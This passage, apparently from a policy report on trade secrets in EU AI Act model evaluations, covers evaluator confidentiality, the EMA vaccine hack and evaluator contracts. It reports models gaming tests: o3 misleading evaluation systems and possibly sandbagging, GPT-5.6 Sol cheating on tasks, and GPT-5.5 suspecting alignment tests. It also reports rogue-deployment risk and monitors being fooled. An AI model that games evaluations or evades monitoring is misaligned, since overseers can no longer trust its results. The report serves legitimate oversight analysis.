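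That response fits the problem badly. The Commission considers previous appointments to judge whether an expert is independent of providers, and testing a rival on the Commission's behalf does not make the expert dependent on that rival. The regulation also does not specify whether earlier work should count for or against an expert. A provider that objects to an expert who has just come from a competitor's offices has the same difficulty, because its observations must concern the appointment criteria, which do not cover what the expert already knows.

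The Commission would find it hard to apply a complete ban on evaluators testing rival providers' models, because few organisations do this work. Experts from 19 organisations took part in the AI Office's July workshop on external evaluators, while more than 30 companies received information requests in August. Only some of those companies have models that the Commission is likely to test, and the workshop did not include everyone in the field. Even so, the Commission would soon run out of the best candidates if each evaluator could work on only one provider's models. Experts who have tested several models are also better at the job, because they can tell whether a result is unusual.

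The risk from the expert's memory depends on the form of access. Nobody can memorise billions of weights, so the danger there is a copied file, which security measures and deletion can deal with. But a skilled engineer who reads source code and internal discussions for a month will remember how the provider filtered its data and which experiments it abandoned, long after deleting every file.

An engineer who has evaluated one provider's model for the Commission might later join a rival. If they rebuild the first provider's filtering software from memory and give it to their new colleagues, they have disclosed a trade secret and broken their duty of professional secrecy, which covers this case well. If they advise a colleague against a certain experiment, they may also have disclosed a trade secret, but professional secrecy gives little protection in practice because the first provider is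 unlikely to find out. If they only use what they know to choose their own projects, they have disclosed nothing, and professional secrecy does not cover this use.

Article 3 of the regulation does not expressly ban evaluators from using the information, a restriction that would go further than a duty of silence. The duty to delete data once its purpose is over may imply a limit on use, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that. The AI rules impose clearer duties on other people. A panel rapporteur declares that they will use documents only for the stated purpose. The outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's case file for an accused provider may not use it for any other purpose. For three years after the investigation, they must also inform the Commission if they go to work for that provider or one of its competitors.

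Evaluators thus have some of the deepest access to developers' information, but the express rules on how they may later use that information are the weakest. The Commission can correct this in each evaluator's contract without amending the regulation.

Even a ban on use would be hard to enforce. The first provider would have to prove that the engineer avoided an experiment because of what they had read, rather than through ordinary good judgement. The Trade Secrets Directive also leaves employees free to use experience and skills they honestly acquired at work, and courts would find it similarly hard to separate an evaluator's experience from the secrets that helped form it.

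Uuk's proposal to bar evaluators from joining any provider for 12 months would do more to protect trade secrets. AI changes so quickly that much of what an evaluator remembers would be out of date before a rival could benefit from it. Uuk proposed the rule for a different reason, to stop experts from writing lenient reports in the hope of a job. The industry groups did not ask for it in their submissions, although they were concerned about trade secrets.

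A cooling-off period would make it harder to recruit evaluators. Uuk himself was worried about the shortage of qualified people, and suggested letting experts move straight from AI companies into evaluation work until August 2028. Some of them would refuse if they could not return to those companies for a year afterwards, unless the Commission paid them enough to make up for it.

Providers in California already risk losing their methods when employees leave for competitors, and an evaluator adds little to that risk. AI companies regularly hire engineers from one another, and those engineers know far more about their former employer than an evaluator could learn in a few weeks. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

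A provider chooses its employees but cannot refuse an evaluator. An evaluator might also work inside three competing laboratories in a single year, which an employee rarely does. The evaluator could then give information away just by asking a question. If an evaluator who has examined one provider asks another provider's engineers whether they have tried a certain way of filtering data, the engineers may guess that the first provider has tried it and that it was worth asking about.

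A workable rule would depend on the kind of access evaluators have had. People who test models through an API learn little about how a provider built them and could reasonably test competitors' models too. Those who have read one provider's source code or training records should not read a close rival's for a year or so. During that time, the Commission could assign another team member to review the rival's material, while the first expert continued to run behavioural tests.

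The AI Office is now considering safeguards of this kind for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a provider for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, lists cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators among the subjects that a workshop in January 2027 may discuss. Cooling-off periods help protect trade secrets. Rotation stops evaluators from growing too friendly with the staff they check, but it also exposes trade secrets to more people. If two evaluators are replaced every six months, eight people rather than two will know the provider's methods after two years.

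## The theft of vaccine files from the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) discovered that intruders had broken into its systems and taken confidential files on COVID-19 vaccines. No published account of the attack suggests that an expert or official broke a promise of secrecy. The rules for panel members and evaluators would not have prevented the theft, because they mostly govern what people may read and repeat.

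### How the agency uses outside experts

The EMA assesses medicines for the whole EU, and the European Commission authorises them on its advice. A company seeking approval sends the agency a dossier containing its laboratory work, its clinical trial results and a detailed description of how it makes the product. That description usually contains the most valuable trade secrets.

A committee of experts nominated by the Member States does the scientific assessment. It appoints one member as rapporteur and another as co-rapporteur, and each works with a team of assessors, usually from a national medicines agency. The teams read the dossier and send questions to the company. The committee then adopts an opinion, and it can also consult outside specialists, such as hospital doctors.

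These experts declare their interests and sign a confidentiality undertaking. Regulation 726/2004, which governed the agency at the time, also imposed professional secrecy on committee members, experts and staff, even after they left.

A medicines rapporteur automatically gets the full dossier, whereas a rapporteur on the AI Act's scientific panel has to show why each request is necessary. The main reason is that a drug company has to supply evidence that satisfies the regulator before it can sell its product, while an AI provider can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The medicines system lets experts see much more, but it also gathers competing companies' secrets in one agency's computers.

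### What the intruders took

The EMA announced the attack on 9 December 2020. In an early update, it said it had hired a specialist firm to help with the investigation and to strengthen its security. It later said that the intruders had entered only one IT application and had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the intruders saw files belonging to Pfizer and BioNTech, as well as documents that Moderna had supplied before its formal application.

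How the intruders got in is only partly known. According to DutchNews' *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), the agency discovered the intrusion because an employee's account, which the intruders were using, was logging in at unusual times. They had bypassed two-step verification, which should stop anyone who has only a stolen password, but it was unclear how.

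In 2021 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, citing unnamed sources, blamed both China and Russia for attacks on the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to Engadget's summary, Chinese hackers attacked in the first half of 2020 and Russian hackers later that year. The Russians reportedly had access for more than a month and wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and how much. Gizmodo reported that the Chinese hackers got in through a German university. The EMA declined to comment on the report, and both governments have in the past denied sponsoring such attacks.

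If the report about the German university is right, it matters for the AI Act because most members of the scientific panel work in academia, and an intruder might find a university's network easier to enter than the Commission's. Panel members read a provider's documents through the AI Office's secure means of access, which reduces this risk. Appointed evaluators may rely on their own security arrangements, so the Commission's check of those arrangements before appointment is important.

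### What appeared online

The stolen files surfaced in January 2021. The Italian security firm Yarix found 50 files about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on the dark web, according to FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*. The Dutch news organisation Follow the Money described a collection of about 20 documents totalling some 900 pages. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analysis released by the Dutch health ministry, lists leaked emails from the agency's top management, confidential reports by its scientific staff and presentations by the two companies.

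The documents dated from the second half of November 2020. Follow the Money concluded that the agency's staff still had questions about the vaccine then and that the Commission was pressing hard for a quick approval. It could not tell from the documents whether any questions had remained unanswered or whether the pressure had changed the timetable.

On 15 January EMA said that the intruders had manipulated some of the emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later it said, more narrowly, that the individual emails were authentic but that the intruders had selected and combined material from different users, taken screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles.

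Follow the Money complained that the agency, citing the police investigation, refused to provide evidence of the manipulation. An institution in this position also cannot easily correct a misleading extract, because the best answer is the rest of the file, which is confidential too. Someone who stole files from an evaluation of an AI model could similarly publish an evaluator's worried email and leave out a later one in which the evaluator traced the alarming result to a fault in the test.

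The immediate damage seems to have been modest. The agency kept to its timetable, and the EU authorised the first two vaccines in late December and early January. The Dutch analyst found little effect on public trust in the Netherlands, where willingness to be vaccinated was rising. However, the analyst warned that the hackers had published only part of what they took and might time another release to do more harm. None of these accounts describes a rival using the files to make a vaccine.

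### Secrecy and security

Secrecy is a person's duty not to disclose information, and it could have stopped the Commission officials who chose to hand over documents in the Adams and AKZO cases. Intruders have not taken on that duty, so security measures are needed to keep them out.

The Trade Secrets Directive makes the break-in unlawful, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to appear before a Dutch court. If the thief publishes the files and the information becomes generally known, the company also loses its protection against later users.

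It is also harder to hold a regulator responsible for a theft than for a leak. An expert who leaks a document has plainly broken a duty. After a break-in, the company has to show that the regulator's security was inadequate, and a skilled attacker can defeat even adequate security. The regulator would hold most of the technical evidence, and a criminal investigation might keep it confidential for years.

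Limiting the number of readers helps with both problems, because an intruder who takes over an expert's account can see whatever that expert can see. The AI Office can reduce the risk of theft by giving only three panel members access and closing their accounts after two weeks. Refusing them access altogether would not remove the risk, since the provider's documents would still be on the Commission's servers.

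### Later breaches at EU institutions

Attackers have continued to target the EU's institutions. CERT-EU, the institutions' cybersecurity service, responded to nine significant incidents in 2025 and tracked 174 groups or individuals that posed a threat, according to its *Taking 'execute logging' a bit too literally*.

In March 2026 criminals broke into the cloud account behind the Commission's public websites. CERT-EU (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a tool organisations use to scan their software for weaknesses. Attackers had tampered with the tool, and the Commission installed the altered version through its normal updates. On 19 March the attackers used it to obtain a digital key to the account. The Commission noticed the breach five days later. On 28 March an extortion group published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

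The data came from websites run for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission. The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* names the EMA among those potentially affected. CERT-EU confirmed that the data included names and email addresses. It also found nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email, mostly automated notices with little content. The attackers could have used the stolen key to get into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they did.

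The Commission detected another attack on 22 October 2026. The attackers used AI tools and disrupted internal applications, mainly for human resources, for around ten days, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). On 19 November the Commission said it had no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. Four days later it warned outside users of its EU Academy training website that attackers had taken names, email addresses and other data, as ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports. A spokesman would not say whether the attack was under control.

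Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) points to China, but the Commission has not publicly named a culprit.

None of these reports mentions files from AI providers. Public websites and personnel systems are also poor evidence of how well the Commission protects its most sensitive documents. The timing is still concerning because the Commission was asking AI companies that same autumn for information that included how they protect their models from theft. A thief who obtained their answers together could compare the companies' defences and target the company with the weakest.

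The way the Commission communicated about the October attack is a more direct concern. Its main staff union complained that employees had learned of the attack from the press, according to Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026). The Commission's spokesman said that it had informed those affected in line with standard practice, and that revealing its countermeasures could weaken them. That risk is a good reason to say little in public, but it hardly justifies delaying the private warning that the Adams judgment seems to require when a company's secrets may have been stolen.

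### Why stolen weights are a greater danger

A company that obtained Pfizer's dossier would still have needed a factory, scarce ingredients, clinical trials and a regulator's approval. A thief with a model's weights already has the finished product and can remove its safeguards with further training, so a theft from a regulator could endanger the public as well as the provider's business. Pfizer could also have enforced its patents against a copycat after the leak, but an AI provider would usually lack that remedy because patents seldom cover a model's weights.

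The 2024 RAND report on securing weights, which BSA cited against the Commission's draft, sets out five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's researchers concluded that AI companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The EMA's alleged attackers were states, so a regulator that keeps a copy of valuable weights should plan for the upper levels.

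Attackers' tools have improved since then. CERT-EU linked recent attacks to ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems, and expects it to make automated attacks faster, more frequent and more successful. Weaker groups may therefore be able to mount attacks that once needed a skilled team.

The weights are easier to defend in one respect, because their size makes them slow to copy out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, about 11 times the compressed data stolen from the Commission in March. If the system that holds it can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take almost three years. The same limit would not protect documents, since all 900 pages of the leaked vaccine papers would probably fit within the first day's allowance.

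### Bringing the expert to the secret

The Commission can avoid holding a copy by sending its experts to the provider. Medicines regulators already work partly this way, since their inspectors visit factories as well as reading dossiers. The main options for examining AI models differ in what they expose to theft and in the kind of influence they leave the provider.

| Arrangement | What leaves the provider | Cost in independence |
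|---|---|---|
| Files sent to the AI Office | Copies of the files | Low once the files arrive, although the provider prepares them |
| Secure room at the provider's offices | Notes and findings | The provider controls the room and equipment, and may see what the expert opens |
| Secure computing environment | Test results | The provider runs the machines, may watch the tests and could supply the wrong model |
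| Embedded evaluators | Reports, possibly with redactions | Evaluators depend on daily cooperation from the people they assess |
| Hungary's proposed EU team | Reports and decisions to intervene | The team shares responsibility for models it allows to continue |

A secure room suits source code and internal reports. The expert reads them on a computer with no internet connection, leaves their phone outside and takes away only notes that someone has checked. That person should work for the Commission, because a provider that checked the notes would learn what the expert found suspicious before the expert started writing the report.

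Evaluators working in a secure computing environment on the provider's machines need to confirm that they are testing the model that customers use. One way is to compare the model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, with the fingerprint of the version in service. The evaluators have to calculate both fingerprints themselves, because a provider willing to swap the model could also supply a false fingerprint. The Commission's power to demand access to the hosting infrastructure should make this check possible.

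The European Commission's call for its January 2027 workshop suggests that embedded evaluators, who stay inside a provider for a long time, might see training data, incident records and models the provider uses only internally, and might get advance notice of new training methods. The AI Office has not decided whether they should be present continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals.

Long stays have advantages. An evaluator who has been with a provider for six months knows which meetings matter, while a visitor sees the documents that the provider prepared for the visit. But the evaluator also gets to know the staff. An evaluator who reports an engineer's shortcut one day may need that engineer's help the next day to find a missing test record, and will be tempted to describe the shortcut gently.

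The AI Office is also asking how to judge evaluators whose earlier work is confidential. If evaluators cannot show the Commission their reports, the companies they assessed are the obvious ones to vouch for them, which would give providers a say in who qualifies.

Another question for the workshop is when a provider may redact an evaluator's report or delay its publication. The call suggests that reports could mark each redaction and state whether it affects the conclusions. The evaluator should write that statement, since the provider has an interest in calling every redaction harmless. The AI Office also raises the possibility that evaluators could publish a list of the access they received and were refused. Such a list would reveal few technical secrets and would make it harder for a provider to present a restricted inspection as a full one.

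Without a legal right of entry, the evaluators also depend on the provider's goodwill. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. An evaluator appointed by the Commission depends less on goodwill, because a provider that refuses access can be fined, but the Commission would struggle to show that a permanent presence is strictly necessary.

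### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), the team would join AI companies' work during development and testing and carry out risk assessments. It could intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping development of a model it judged too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued on 1 December that governments should not rely on voluntary commitments like Amodei's.

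The proposal would solve one problem with embedded evaluators, because the experts would not need an invitation to work in the laboratory. If the EU employed them, Article 339 would also bind them directly as its servants. They would still rely on the company's staff to explain what they were looking at. Because the staff would know that the experts could stop their project, they would have a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to avoid putting their doubts in writing.

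The power to stop a model could compromise the team's independence. If the team examines a model in March, lets development continue and then finds a serious danger in September, reporting the danger would mean admitting that it may have missed something in March. A separate group of experts who had no part in the first decision would find the danger easier to report.

The EU would probably need new legislation, since the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The EU also has no power to send inspectors into offices in California without American consent. It could make access a condition of selling in the EU, but a company might then delay its European release or keep its most advanced work in a model it never sells there.

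Even a team working inside the laboratory could not keep every secret there. A company ordered to stop developing a model could challenge the order in court, and the EU would have to defend it with evidence. Test reports and internal messages would then go to officials, lawyers and judges. The files most likely to leave the laboratory would be those about the models the team considered most dangerous.

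## Evaluators working under contract with the developer

OpenAI has let outside organisations test its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, more than three years before the Commission gained the power to test a model. The provider chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and binds it by contract. No regulator takes part. Providers still use such contracts alongside the AI Act's rules.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives several reasons for a developer to engage an evaluator. The evaluator can check the developer's own tests, test the model by a different method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Developers choose when to bring evaluators in and how much to involve them.

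### What the contracts control

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. Even the evaluators' names may be confidential. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named several of its testers, including Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Another company preferred not to identify the organisations it had used.

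OpenAI has been unusually open about its terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its agreements, which include these rules:

- The evaluator must keep confidential what it learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, along with its own findings and the terms of the contract.
- It may use this information only to do the work for OpenAI.
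- It may publish non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing.
- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain secret.
- The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

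The rule on unreleased models may matter most for safety. A model's test outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the planned publication date. Suppose an evaluator tests the model that might help an amateur hack a hospital, once with its safeguards and once without. Once OpenAI releases the version with safeguards, the results for that version are no longer confidential under this rule. OpenAI never releases the version without safeguards, so it can still veto publication of those results, although they are the best evidence of what a criminal could do with stolen weights.

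OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

### How a contract differs from professional secrecy

An evaluator under contract with a developer promises that company confidentiality by private agreement, and the company can choose to enforce or waive the promise. Experts who work for the Commission are instead bound by professional secrecy under public law.

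| | OpenAI's published contract terms | Professional secrecy for an appointed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Almost anything the evaluator learns through the work, including its own findings | Information that few people know, if disclosure could seriously harm an interest worthy of protection |
| Who decides on publication | OpenAI | The Commission, subject to the courts |
| Use for other purposes | Expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |
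| How long it lasts | Two years in one excerpt, longer for trade secrets | Continues after the appointment, but courts presume that information loses its secrecy after five years |

The evaluator's contract covers far more information than professional secrecy does. Professional secrecy would probably not protect a memo about hiding test results from the AI Office, but under OpenAI's terms the memo would be confidential simply because the evaluator came across it during the work. If the evaluator revealed the memo, the misconduct exception in the Trade Secrets Directive would help against a trade secret claim but might not defeat a claim for breach of contract.

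The contract also protects genuine secrets better in one respect, because it bans the evaluator from using them elsewhere.

Fulfilling both kinds of duty depends on how carefully the evaluator handles information. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. The policy mainly guards against leaks through conversation and computer systems, but limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from insiders.

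Providers have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers earlier in 2026 stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed the organisation's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI has also reported incidents in which a misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet during external cybersecurity evaluations.

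### METR's evaluation of o3

In April 2025 METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR had relatively little time for testing and used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would produce higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The news site The Decoder reported METR's finding that o3 would mislead evaluation systems to get better results.

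METR also warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk quotes. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. An evaluator who sees only the answers cannot easily distinguish this from a lack of skill. METR added that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret its results.

Uuk cited this evaluation in support of the Commission's power to demand weights and access to hosting infrastructure, but it supports a more modest demand. By Uuk's own account, METR needed the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging. This is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and a provider can supply it through an API without exposing the weights. OpenAI soon began to do so. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's and Apollo's access to reasoning records began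 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o3.

### What evaluators found with more access

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the same article, shows why a model's reasoning matters to an evaluator. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. A model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the result.

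Closer examination can also lower an estimate of a model's abilities. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. The estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six when human reviewers discounted the successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

An evaluator's computing budget also affects the results. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A provider that withholds no documents could therefore still make a model look less dangerous by giving the evaluator too little computing power.

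Trade secrecy can limit an evaluation more directly. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that an evaluator may be unable to repeat a provider's test exactly if the techniques depend on sensitive intellectual property. This matters most when a provider reports that a model is just below a danger threshold, because a small difference in the prompts or scoring could put the model above it.

By June 2026 METR had much better access than it had for o3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved. METR still could not measure the time horizon reliably, because the model cheated so often:

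- If METR counted the cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11 hours.
- If METR discarded those attempts, it was 71 hours.
- If METR counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. More access to the model would not have resolved how to score cheating, although better-designed tasks might have prevented some of it.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

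### A report that companies could not veto

METR had already tried a different arrangement in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

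METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its deep access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible because an evaluator cannot assess a company's internal monitoring by questioning a model through an API.

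The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. They could also redact facts, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its threshold for contesting redactions was relatively high. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report is easier to judge because it discloses these compromises.

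Evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and disabled or fooled some of those systems with modest effort. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, run with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found weaknesses that would be hard to discover from outside.

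### How much access an evaluation needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a common vocabulary for these arrangements. The researchers surveyed public evaluation reports, existing standards and technical research, and consulted experts. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time available, and combine these into three levels.

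| Level | Access to the model | Information, beyond the previous level | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including with safeguards off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
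| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's data and see the probability of each word it might produce | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, safety-filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

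At AL1, the evaluator could answer much of the question about the hospital network by testing the model without its safeguards. The answer would be less reliable if the model were hiding its ability. At AL2, the evaluator could retrain the model on hacking tasks to reveal that ability.

The elements also depend on one another. If a provider allows only a week, it gains little by handing over thousands of pages, because the evaluator has no time to read them. A provider worried about sharing documents can partly compensate by giving deeper access to the model.

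Deeper access also carries risks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, temporary accounts, access logs and non-disclosure agreements. They think the leading companies could provide AL2 today.

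The study does not measure how much each level of access improves an evaluation, which would require several teams to test the same model with different access. The evidence it cites for white-box methods comes mainly from open models, because outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on closed ones. Its levels are also based on what companies have published, and confidential contracts may have granted evaluators more access.

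The study's findings on time are easier to check. Anthropic, a leading company, had recently given outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is about a quarter of the 20 business days required even at AL1, the level the study labels "best practice".

### What the Code of Practice asks

The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, this is enough time for most evaluations. The Code also requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access and information, but does not specify what is appropriate for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues read their AL1 as the minimum, which is their interpretation rather than the AI Office's.

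The Code is more specific about monitoring after release, when signatories must give external evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. This is persuasive, because a danger found before release is easier to fix.

Companies resisted stronger wording while independent experts were drafting the Code. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, arguing that companies normally admitted selected evaluators under strict security and confidentiality rules. A paper on the next draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, proposed making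 external evaluation optional and dropping the emphasis on grey-box and white-box access.

These papers invoked trade secrets mainly against documentation requirements, such as describing how a model's architecture departs from standard designs and how the provider generates synthetic training data. Against external evaluators, they relied more on the arguments that the AI Act allows internal testing, that qualified evaluators are scarce, and that the science is immature. Trade secrecy was the weaker argument against giving evaluators access, because they can learn a great deal from a model without reading its architecture documents.

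The final Code keeps external evaluation as a commitment but exempts a signatory if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception gives the AI Office a reason to say clearly who counts as qualified.

### How the AI Office would score evaluators

The AI Office set out a proposal at its workshop in July 2026, and on 21 October it published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission, evaluators should know the field in which they assess a risk, have the skills to run evaluations, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office wants to make at least part of its scoring system public.

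The participants generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer rules on scoring and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is hard to score, as the example of METR shows. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Using the credit to test the provider's own model seems harmless, since the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for the test. But METR also uses the credit for its research and engineering, which makes it a benefit that a company could withdraw. An evaluator that accepts a fee from the provider is even more dependent.

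METR also has a small contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. Its expertise is useful to both the regulator and the companies. But when the Commission appoints its own evaluators, it must consider their recent contracts with providers, so the most experienced organisations may look less independent than others.

A provider's right to approve the evaluator's report should weigh heavily in the score. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the provider is less independent if it needs the provider's permission to publish a warning. To score this properly, the AI Office would have to read the contract, which may be confidential.

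### Whether the arrangement works

Contracts have advantages over official evaluations. A provider can give an evaluator access within days, without waiting for the Commission to consult the AI Board and adopt a decision. It can also give access to models that it has not released or uses only internally, which the AI Act may not cover. The four companies in METR's risk assessment gave METR such access before the Commission had the power to evaluate models. They might have disclosed less if METR had been able to fine them.

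The same freedom lets a provider avoid evaluators it dislikes, or end the work when the results become awkward. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors must rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their account of the problem still fits METR's descriptions of its own contracts.

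The main weakness is that the provider decides what is confidential in a report about its own product. It may use that power fairly, as OpenAI appears to have done with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers know how the review worked only because METR described it, and another evaluator's contract might forbid such a description.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full version. A provider's contract with the evaluator could allow the evaluator to send the full report to the AI Office, where Article 78 would protect the secrets in it. Without such a clause, the AI Office can still demand the report from the provider under Article 91, but only if it knows the report exists.

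## Who decides what counts as a secret

A company that calls a document a trade secret may be right or may be trying to avoid scrutiny. AKZO established that in competition cases the European Commission decides whether the claim is valid, subject to review by the courts. In February 2025 the EU's highest court took a similar approach in data protection law, in a dispute over a phone contract.

### A credit check in Vienna

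In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer identified as CK lost a contract because of an automated credit check. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the company that ran the check, to explain how the result was reached. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret, it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

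The company lost in October 2019, but CK still learned nothing new. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already explained enough. CK then went to a Vienna court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the real assessment had lost her the contract. The court's expert concluded that she needed the formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over a year.

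The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether trade secrecy could prevent this. The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation she could understand of which of her data the company had used and how. A bare formula would not be enough, but it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Anything the company considered a trade secret had to go to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much CK could see. Austria could not adopt a general rule in favour of secrecy, because the rights and interests involved must be balanced case by case and a Member State cannot fix the result in advance.

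### Trade secrecy mediated by an authority

Based on this judgment, Margoni and King propose that an authority should review secrecy claims. In their model, which they call authority-mediated trade secrecy, the company has to show that specific information meets the legal definition of a trade secret and that keeping it secret is necessary. Even if the authority accepts the claim, the company has to describe the information in general terms that an outsider can understand.

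They find a parallel in public procurement. In Antea Polska (C-54/21, 2022), the Court held that a public body may not simply accept a bidder's statement that part of its bid is secret. It must ask for evidence and assess the claim itself. Even if the information is secret, the body must disclose its essential content in a neutral form, as far as possible.

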